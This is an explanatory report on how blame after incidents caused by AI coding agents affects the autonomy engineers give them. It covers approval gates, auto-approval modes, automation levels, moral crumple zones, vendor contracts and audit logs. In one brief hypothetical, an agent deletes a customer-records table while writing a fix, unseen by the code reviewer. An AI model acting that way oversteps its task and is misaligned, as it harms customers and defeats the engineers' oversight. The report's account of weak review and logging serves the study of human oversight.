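# How blame after agent-caused incidents affects how much autonomy engineers give AI agents

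## Agents, approvals and blame in software teams

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also acts, for example by running commands, changing files or deploying software. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines of code that a programmer could accept or ignore. An agent works through a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, in many steps, and someone has to decide which steps need a person's permission. An agent's autonomy is how much it may decide and do without a person's approval. Engineers adjust it all the time, often just by clicking through a permission prompt or switching the prompts off.

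When an agent breaks something, someone decides who was at fault. It may be the engineer who approved the change, the team that gave the agent its access, or the vendor. Engineers can expect that judgment, and this may affect how much autonomy they give agents.

By 2026 this was an ordinary problem at work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals that April for *Agents on a leash* (2026). It found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. More than 30,000 people answered the site's larger annual survey later in the year. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of the respondents who use AI work with coding agents, and 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. While 67% use AI to generate code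 in areas they already know, only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software in production, where customers depend on it.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that these respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own channels, and that the company reworded its question about AI use in 2026. The year-on-year jump is therefore only a rough estimate. Code repositories offer a check that does not rely on self-reports. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and commits (saved sets of changes) that list an agent as author. On their conservative count, 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 had such traces, against 26% of 127,670 older projects.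 Many of the newer projects are themselves AI tools, so the 72% figure is probably too high for software in general. Adoption was still quick, with most of the uptake in the group's earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), occurring between March and October 2025.

Most users still keep a hand on the agent. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### One change, from task to deployment

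*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides the process of fixing software into nine events, from task assignment to deployment, and uses vendors' documentation to establish who may act at each one. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is the best documented of the four tools examined.

A person writes up the fault and assigns it to the agent, which requires write access to the repository, the shared store of the project's code. The agent then drafts a plan that the person can read, but it does not wait for approval. (Claude Code and Cursor, two other coding agents, have an optional mode in which the agent edits nothing until a person accepts the plan.) Next, the agent writes the fix on a branch, a separate line of work from the main version, and saves it in commits. GitHub lists the agent as each commit's author and the person who assigned the task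 as co-author, and links the commit to a log of the session. While the agent works, a person can watch and interrupt, and the shop's customers see no change.

When the fix is ready, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch to the main version. This is the first real gate, because GitHub by default holds back the project's automated workflows, such as its tests, until someone with write access clicks a button to let them run. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but Farrag and Saber point out that someone who has read none of it can click the button just as easily. Teams can also turn off this approval requirement.

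In the code review that follows, a person reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and approves it or asks for changes. Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. If the team has turned on required approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task does not count, so a second person has to review the change. Merging puts the fix into the main version, and deployment puts the main version onto the servers that customers use. A team can name people who must approve each deployment. After deployment, people can watch for trouble and roll the change back, but they can no longer stop it from reaching customers.

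Other vendors involve a person at a different point. Cursor, for instance, documents an agent that approves low-risk pull requests, with the user setting the risk threshold. Farrag and Saber list fifteen mechanisms across the four tools that hold work back until a check occurs. Thirteen of them are gates that a team turns on, can turn off, or may have permission to bypass. So someone on the customer's side usually chose how much checking an agent's work gets before it reaches production, even if only by leaving a default in place.

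### Approving code and approving actions

A pull request shows what the agent wrote, but it may not show what the agent did along the way, such as which files it read, which packages it installed, or which commands it ran against a database. Many agents ask the developer for permission before taking steps like these. Developers therefore approve individual actions as well as pull requests, and these two kinds of approval differ in ways that matter for blame.

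Code review happens after the work is done but before it affects customers. The reviewer can read the diff and return to it the next day. Action approval happens in the middle of a task, often as a request to run a single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and the approved action takes effect immediately. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. A reviewer could read every line of the tax fix, find nothing wrong, and not know that the agent deleted a table of customer records while producing it.

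The auto-approval setting lets an agent act without asking permission each time. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub calls the permission prompt a key safety mechanism for agents that run on a developer's own machine, and in the same document describes an autopilot mode that removes the prompt.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In the survey, 21% of respondents often did so for reading secrets or other sensitive files, and 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools. Of the developers who said they read most or all of the agent's code with care, 61% often let one or more of these types through without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely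 to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. The respondents were volunteers describing their own everyday caution, and their answers don't measure how fear of blame affects it.

Ease of checking probably explains part of the gap. In its annual survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% of respondents trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while only 7% trust it for many tasks including important work decisions. A diff gives the developer something to verify, but a one-line request to run a script may give very little. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed kept or audited logs of what their agents had done.

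### Five levels of automation

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 448 developers at Microsoft, uses a scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris to compare how much control people give up. The scale ranks arrangements by who decides and who acts. The right-hand column below applies it to the double tax charge.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | Fixing the double tax charge |
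|---|---|---|
| 1. None | The developer does both. | The developer finds the fault and writes the fix without AI. |
| 2. Decision support | AI suggests; the developer decides and acts. | The agent points to the line that adds tax twice, and the developer rewrites it. |
| 3. Consensual | AI acts, but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off. | The agent writes the fix and opens a pull request, which waits for the developer's approval. |
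| 4. Monitored | AI decides and acts; the developer may veto. | The agent merges the fix and notifies the developer, who can reverse it. |
| 5. Full automation | AI decides and acts. | The agent spots the fault, fixes it and deploys the fix, and nobody has to look. |

Choudhuri and colleagues highlight two boundaries. The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where AI moves from suggesting work to producing it, subject to a person's approval. The decision-making boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where an optional veto replaces required approval. Level 3 therefore has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an agent's action or output before it takes effect, and level 4 does not. If the developer is at lunch, a fix waits for approval at level 3 but ships without it at level 4.

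The scale describes what an agent is permitted to do, which is a poor guide to how closely engineers check its work. An engineer who approves every pull request without reading it is nominally working at level 3, but the team gets hardly more checking than it would at level 5. One agent can also operate at several levels at once. A team may require approval for every merge while its developers auto-approve shell commands. Those commands then run at level 4 if the developer is watching the screen and at something close to level 5 if not. Anyone who claims that engineers grant "more" or "less" autonomy therefore has to specify over which actions.

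### Blame, accountability and liability

Now suppose the agent's fix stops the shop from charging any sales tax, but an engineer approves it and nobody notices the mistake until after the weekend.

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and answer for a decision or result, whether or not anything goes wrong, so the engineer was accountable before anything happened. Farrag and Saber use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum that may question the actor, pass judgment and attach consequences. In a software team, the forum is usually a manager or the engineer's colleagues. One Microsoft developer told Choudhuri and colleagues that approving a code review "puts my name on it and makes me partially responsible for it", which applies to changes that work as well as those that fail.

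Blame is the judgment, made after an incident, that a person or organization is at fault for the harm, together with any penalty that follows. The shop's managers might decide that the engineer was careless and take away their right to approve changes, or they might fault whoever left the tax calculation without proper tests. If the engineer had little real control over what the agent did, blaming them would make them what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

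Liability is legal responsibility for a loss. The shop may owe the tax authority the missing money regardless of who clicked the button, and whether it can recover any of that money from the agent's vendor depends largely on the contract. Under Cursor's terms, for example, the customer assumes all risks of code that runs automatically without review, including data loss and outages. The engineer may have no legal liability but still lose a promotion because of the weekend's work.

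Studies of this subject tend to measure one of the three but can be mistaken for studies of another. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers how accountable they felt for a task, and Farrag and Saber read contracts and product documentation, but neither group observed anyone taking the blame.

Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, as when the engineer approves the tax fix because the agent's summary was confidently worded. A blameless incident review, also called a blameless postmortem, is a written analysis of a failure in which a team looks for causes in the system and does not punish individuals for honest mistakes.

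### What expected blame could do

If the shop does punish the engineer and the rest of the team hears about it, they would presumably hold on to control. They would turn auto-approval off, read diffs more slowly, and keep the agent at level 2 for anything that involves money.

Fear of blame could also lead engineers to give agents more autonomy. An approval attaches a name to a change, so an engineer who doesn't want their name on it has some reason to prefer that nobody approve it. This becomes more attractive if management has told everyone to use agents, since the engineer can then say that they followed the policy. Overruling the agent and being wrong may look worse than having gone along with it.

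A third possibility is that the approval step stays but checks little. A reviewer can spend an hour reading a large diff or a second clicking approve, and the approval looks the same in the record. Farrag and Saber cite Romanchuk and Bondar's term for this, "ritual review", in which the reviewer's decision to approve or reject no longer depends on their understanding of the change. Romanchuk and Bondar present it as an analysis of organizations and give no data on how often it happens.

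The first and third responses can look identical from outside because both leave a person approving every change. A company that only counted approvals couldn't tell a team that had become careful from one that had become defensive. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what engineers read before they approved changes, and how that changed after a colleague was blamed. No known study has tracked this through a real agent incident. The available evidence is indirect, and comes from contracts, surveys, usage records, company accounts of outages, and experiments on people working with other kinds of automation.

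## Why blame tends to fall on the nearest person

The engineer who approved the shop's failed tax fix is easy to identify. The people who built the agent, chose its default settings or decided that one approval was enough are harder to find, and some of them work for another company. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame has fallen on the human operator in a similar way after accidents with older kinds of automation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a collision to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

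### How the crumple zone forms

Designers give an automated system control of most of the work that an operator used to do, and leave the operator to watch it and step in when something unusual happens. People do this badly because their attention drifts, their skills fade without practice, and they often have to take over in situations the designers did not foresee.

Responsibility stays with the human operator even when a machine takes over control. For decades, a US federal rule has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computer handles, and courts have consistently upheld the rule.

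Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. They certify the software but not the handover between software and pilot. If a bad handover causes a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Blame can fall on the nearest person without anyone planning it, which is why Elish considers it more than scapegoating. Software has rough equivalents. Vendors' terms typically make the customer responsible for checking an agent's output, and Amazon attributed an outage involving its own coding agent to "user error".

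### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on March 28, 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit while trying to clear a clogged pipe. A backup supply could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, but it jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the control room operators concluded that the system had too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

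The operators did make the accident worse. If they had left the pumps alone, the reactor would probably have survived with little damage. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. No indicator showed that the test valves were closed. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose to keep the reactor running.

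Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points out that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and that "human error" in such accounts nearly always means the operator's error, not the designer's.

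Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so the Airbus switched to manual control and turned off the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the plane. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded. Every pilot learns to push the nose down in a stall, but this pilot kept pulling back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

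Some of what the crew faced would have confused anyone. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so one pilot could push forward while the other pulled back without either feeling it. Airbus knew that this model's tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

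This case supports the argument less well than Three Mile Island does. The nuclear operators lacked the information they needed, but Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. They also had a stall warning and enough altitude to recover. The reason for sharing the blame is the pilots' preparation. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses and had little practice flying one by hand in an emergency. French investigators listed the crew's responses alongside training and the design of the plane's feedback, while American news coverage mostly led with the pilots.

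An engineer approving an agent's command could be in either position. If the request leaves out what the command will delete, the engineer resembles the operators at Three Mile Island. If the request includes this information but the engineer has approved hundreds of harmless requests and no longer reads them, the engineer is more like the pilots.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

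KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* summarizes federal investigators' initial findings. In the last six seconds before the crash, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed, but Uber had set it not to brake hard while the computer was driving and had given it no way to alert the person at the wheel. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber restricted braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The Volvo's factory safety features were also off whenever Uber's software was driving.

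Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down and was reportedly streaming a television show. About a week after the crash, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

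Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, completing the probation would reduce the offense to a misdemeanor, according to ABC15.

Uber also faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, ended its testing in Arizona and, in December 2020, sold its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the main cause, according to Motor Authority. CarAdvice's *Uber autonomous car 'driver' pleads guilty to fatal crash in the US* reported that the NTSB also found Uber had made a "series of development decisions that contributed" to the crash.

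Uber paid money and lost a business, while its employee, Vasquez, received the only criminal conviction. That outcome seems at least partly fair, because Vasquez had one task and was not doing it, but it doesn't fully account for the crash, because Uber had built a system that could recognize an emergency without alerting anyone. A software company could divide the consequences of an outage in the same way, by compensating its customers and disciplining the engineer who clicked approve.

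### Whom people blame in experiments

Unlike famous accidents, experiments can show how people would judge the same mistake by a machine, because researchers can change who made the mistake and keep everything else the same. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had three groups of Americans, recruited online, read about fictional crashes that killed pedestrians. In the cars with shared control, a main driver drove and a standby driver was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

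The crashes came in two forms. In a bad intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver steered into a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them. The average ratings for missed interventions in the first study, which had 786 participants, were as follows.

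| Main driver | Standby driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of standby driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Person | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Person | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The third row corresponds to the position of an engineer who approves an agent's work. The machine made the original mistake and the person failed to catch it, yet the person's blame rating was more than 15 points higher. The person on standby was blamed no more when paired with a machine (72.7) than with another person (74.0). The machine, however, was rated about ten points lower when a person was on standby than when a second machine was. This only partly fits the crumple zone metaphor, in which the operator absorbs blame that belongs elsewhere.

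When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. They also rated people and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain why it received less blame when both drivers made mistakes. Awad and colleagues don't settle on an explanation. The difference disappeared in the third study, in which 973 participants judged cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

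The second study, with 779 participants, compared shared control with full automation. When a fully autonomous car failed to avoid a pedestrian, the car or its maker scored 75.6 and the human occupant 32.6. When the car drove with a person on standby, the car or its maker scored 59.5 and the person 70.2. Giving the person a duty to intervene more than doubled their score. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* describes a similar pattern. Participants held the supervisor more responsible when the AI system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, but they blamed everyone else connected with the system more when it was autonomous.

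These results give people some reason to leave control to the machine. Awad and colleagues speculate that people may come to choose systems that would take the blame in a crash, or may not correct a machine's mistake so that the blame stays with the machine. They did not test either idea.

Their human drivers could also have prevented the crash, whereas Elish's argument is about people with little control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested that point more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Each of the 250 participants read one of five versions of a story in which a car had been driving itself for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, had chosen to look at the entertainment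 system, or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a vacation.

Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but their judgment of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver. Drivers whose minds had wandered got as much blame as drivers who had chosen to read the news.

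Some participants may have thought that being unable to react was no excuse for a distracted driver, who was at fault for becoming distracted. But participants blamed a driver who had been paying full attention only about ten points less than a distracted one, and blame did not shift toward the car or its maker in any version.

Other studies suggest the opposite. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a person, and put more blame on the automation and its designers. The findings may be partly compatible, because the harsher judgments were about crashes that the automation caused, while Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less only when it and a person had both made mistakes.

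A study from medicine is closer to code review. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. The jurors sided against the radiologist more often when an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than when the tool had missed it too. If engineers' managers think the same way, an engineer who wrongly overruled an agent would look worse to them than one who wrongly agreed with it.

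All these participants judged strangers in invented cases, most of them about fatal car crashes. A manager who knows the engineer, still needs their work and has read the logs may judge quite differently. The experiments did not measure blame at work or track anyone's later choices about autonomy.

### Measuring the person's share

Whether the nearest person gets too much blame depends on how much that person contributed to the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring that contribution by how much of the final decision an observer could not have predicted from the machine's part alone.

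The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible outcome. If Z is the final action and Y is the machine's recommendation, the person's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The fraction divides the uncertainty about the person's action when the machine's recommendation is known by the uncertainty when it isn't. A result of 0 means the recommendation fully determines what the person does, and a result of 1 means it makes no difference.

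Suppose an agent screens the shop's pull requests, recommending that the engineer merge half of them and hold the other half. The engineer has the final say and goes against the agent one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Half of all the changes still go through, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the uncertainty left is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

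which gives the engineer a responsibility of 0.47. An engineer who goes against the agent one time in a hundred gets 0.08, and one who never does gets 0. In all three cases the engineer's name is on every merge.

The measure describes a person's average influence over many decisions and does not divide the fault for a particular accident. An engineer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, without reviewing anything, while one who read every line and agreed with an excellent agent would score close to 0.

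Douer and Meyer measured the person's share of the contribution to the outcome in a simulated weapon system that tells targets from harmless objects and leaves the decision to fire to a person. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling them apart, the person's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times as good it was close to zero. When the two were equally good, the person's share was 40% to 60% if both judged accurately and 60% to 80% if both judged poorly. A rule that a human must approve every action is therefore weak evidence of how much the human contributes.

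The model also gave the same result whether the machine waited for approval (level 3 on the five-level scale) or went ahead unless the person stopped it (level 4), as long as the person made the same decisions either way. However, the calculation leaves out time, and a veto can come too late.

In this model, fear of blame could change how heavily a person weighs each kind of mistake. When the machine was three times as good as the person, the person's share was under 10% if both weighed mistakes similarly, but rose to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for acting differed more than tenfold. An engineer who expects punishment for a bad merge and no thanks for a quick one might well set a very different threshold from the agent's, and would then overrule the agent more often even if the agent was the better judge. This prediction comes from an idealized model in which the person is perfectly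 rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Still, it shows that blame can increase a person's real influence over outcomes without improving them for the company.

### Operators at fault and manufacturers in court

Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate an idea and did not count how often operators avoid blame. The article includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians.

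Two features of the case may explain why. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients reported pain. And the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicized accident. If that is right, a team that names a culprit on the day of an outage is more likely to pick the wrong one than a team that first works out what happened.

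Some operators also deserve the blame they get, so a theory that always moved fault from the operator to the designer would be wrong in some cases. In 2026 the NTSB examined a crash in which a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

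Courts sometimes hold the manufacturer partly responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the victims' side. Tesla went to trial, arguing that the driver was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 the jury found the company 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The damages were $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

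In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the appeal, still listed the case as pending in its case tracker that summer.

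The plaintiffs said the car should have had software limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The first two are about how the company managed the driver's use of the system. A similar complaint about a coding agent might be that the vendor let it run on production systems by default, or let people approve commands faster than anyone could read them.

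The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues for blaming McGee alone. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard at the time. Braking for objects outside the lane could also have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and get hit from behind. The brief warns that manufacturers will leave out new safety technology if including some of it makes them liable for not including more.

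The verdict is good evidence that the crumple zone is not inevitable, but it took more than six years and a federal trial, and the jury still put only a third of the fault on Tesla. Most of the company's other cases have not reached a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit on confidential terms over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck and killed its driver. The judge had allowed claims that the company misled customers about what Autopilot could do, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Settlements like this compensate victims without a public finding about who was at fault.

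An engineer inside a company has less protection than a driver in court. The engineer usually has no jury, expert witness or lawyer, and the people who decide who is at fault may have chosen the agent themselves.

### When nobody can fairly take the blame

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite worry, that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed. We normally think it fair to blame people only if they could have known what would happen and done something about it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that its makers could not predict and its users could not control. If it then causes harm, neither group meets both conditions. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

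*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* compares two positions on who is to blame when a robot injures someone. John Danaher argues that the robot is not a suitable target for blame, because it has no beliefs, intentions or sensitivity to moral reasons. People who want to see someone punished may then have no suitable person to punish. Sven Nyholm replies that the robot does not act alone, and that the people who set its goals, supervise it and manage it are responsible for what it does.

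Nyholm's answer seems right about the shop that decided to use an agent, but less convincing about an engineer who supervises the agent only on paper. If supervising makes a person responsible even when they can't do it properly, a company can close any responsibility gap by assigning someone to watch. Elish describes operators as absorbing responsibility where such gaps arise. The gap and the crumple zone can therefore occur in the same accident, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, it can fall on whoever was closest.

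*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of "responsible". The word can mean that someone helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, is legally liable for it, or is morally at fault. In the tax case, the engineer had a duty to review the change and helped cause the loss by approving it. Whether the engineer is also morally at fault depends on whether a careful reviewer would have found the mistake. The manager who says the engineer "was responsible" may have shown only the first two kinds of responsibility.

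A duty can be unreasonable. Porter and colleagues ask whether it is clearly stated, suits the circumstances, is achievable with the support available, and is compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to take instant control of a self-driving car is not achievable. If a manager tells an engineer to review every line an agent writes and also to merge forty pull requests a day, the duty to review is probably neither achievable nor compatible with the engineer's other duties.

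*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the study of industrial disasters, which has found that accidents can happen when every component works as specified and the people involved are doing their best with what they know. On this view, looking for the person at fault is usually the wrong place to start. The paper criticizes AI safety work that relies on monitoring by operators and users for "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" and customers. Its evidence comes from cases such as the Challenger space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX, and it does not examine coding agents. Applied to the shop, though, its argument implies that if the shop disciplines the engineer and changes nothing else, the next person to approve a tax fix will have the same agent, the same thin tests and the same few minutes to read the diff.

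## What terms of service and logs assign to the user

Before an agent touches the shop's tax code, the shop has accepted a contract that covers who is responsible for the result. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared fourteen such documents, mostly terms of service, for nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently read the versions in force in February 2026 and compared what each vendor had written about ownership, responsibility, customers' data and delegated work. The basic terms hardly varied between vendors. Customers receive the rights to whatever the tool produces and are responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

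OpenAI's terms state that users "own the Output" and "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Anthropic's consumer terms state that use of the service is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK" and cap the company's total liability at roughly what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Replit and JetBrains also require customers to indemnify them, which means promising to cover the vendor's losses. Replit's indemnity covers any loss the company suffers because of the customer's use of the platform.

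OpenAI indemnifies business customers against some claims about output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. An engineer who turns off a filter may therefore change who pays in a lawsuit.

Otherwise, the agent's autonomy makes little difference to the user's responsibility. Treude observes that the terms treat delegating work to an agent as a form of use. The shop is as responsible for a fix that the agent planned and wrote overnight as for one that its engineer wrote with the agent's help. Engineers may not know this, because the obligations rarely appear in the product or its developer documentation. Many people see them only when they create an account, and at a company someone in purchasing may have done that for them.

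### Matching the contract to the work

Farrag and Saber compared contracts like these with the software controls that operate on an agent's work. Their 121 documents include product documentation for four coding agents, GitHub's pages on its controls, and eighteen policy documents from seven vendors. For each of their nine workflow events, they looked for answers to five questions, which they call dimensions of accountability. The right-hand column below answers these questions for the shop's tax fix, assuming that GitHub Copilot's agent wrote it.

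| Dimension | Question | The tax fix |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | The agent may open a pull request but may not merge it. |
| Execution | Who did it, and under what name? | The commits list the agent as author and the engineer who assigned the task as co-author. |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does the work stop until they do? | A second person has to approve, if the team has turned that rule on. |
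| Consequence | Do the terms make the vendor or the customer responsible? | The customer. |
| Record | What evidence remains afterwards? | The commits, the pull request and the merge stay in the repository; log entries expire. |

Farrag and Saber searched all eighteen policy documents for words naming the nine events and found no reference to any of them. Words for five events, including review and merge, never appeared, and words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a license. The shop is therefore responsible for "output" in general, and its contract does not specify whether it should check the agent's plan, read the diff or watch the deployment.

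Terms vary more on whether the user must check output than on who is responsible for results. GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched that cover GitHub's volume-license customers, the organizations most likely to run agents at scale. Replit's terms disclaim responsibility for accuracy but do not require the user to check anything. General law may impose a duty to check even when the contract does not, but an engineer could read the whole contract without learning what checking the vendor expects.

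### What the logs leave out

Suppose one engineer at the shop reads every line of the tax fix and runs it against last month's orders before approving it, while another approves a similar fix from a phone without opening it. Both leave an approval. In all the documentation they collected, Farrag and Saber found no artifact recording that a user had carried out the duty to verify. The records show that someone acted, and usually who it was, but not what that person looked at or understood.

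According to GitHub's documentation, its audit log records even less. It logs an approving review and a comment-only review as the same type of event, with no field for the reviewer's verdict. It keeps review entries for 180 days and entries for lower-level Git activity for seven days.

Tools also differ in whose name they attach to an agent's work. Devin, another coding agent, commits code under a bot's name. Claude Code posts its code review replies from the user's GitHub account, with a label in the text saying the agent wrote them. It credits the model as co-author of its commits, but the user can turn that off. Whether someone investigating an outage finds the engineer's name or the agent's on a change could therefore depend on which tool the engineer used.

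Such records help identify who approved a change more than they help clear that person of blame. If the tax fix fails, the shop can find out in a minute who approved it, but an engineer who read every line has no standard way to prove it. Farrag and Saber consider the arrangement consistent with a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, although contracts and manuals cannot show whether this has happened to anyone.

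### A vendor's product that approves changes

Cursor's terms, as updated in August 2026, make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with," its suggestions. Yet Cursor's agent for approving low-risk pull requests does some of that evaluating, up to a risk limit the customer sets. It withholds approval if another AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention.

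On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer can delegate the checking, even to the vendor's own software, and still be responsible for the result, so Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction. They object that the approval takes the same form whether a person or the software judged the change, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer evaluated the change. The automation also runs under the login of whoever configured it until the team moves it to a shared account, so an engineer who chose a risk limit in March could be held responsible for a change in October that no person has read.

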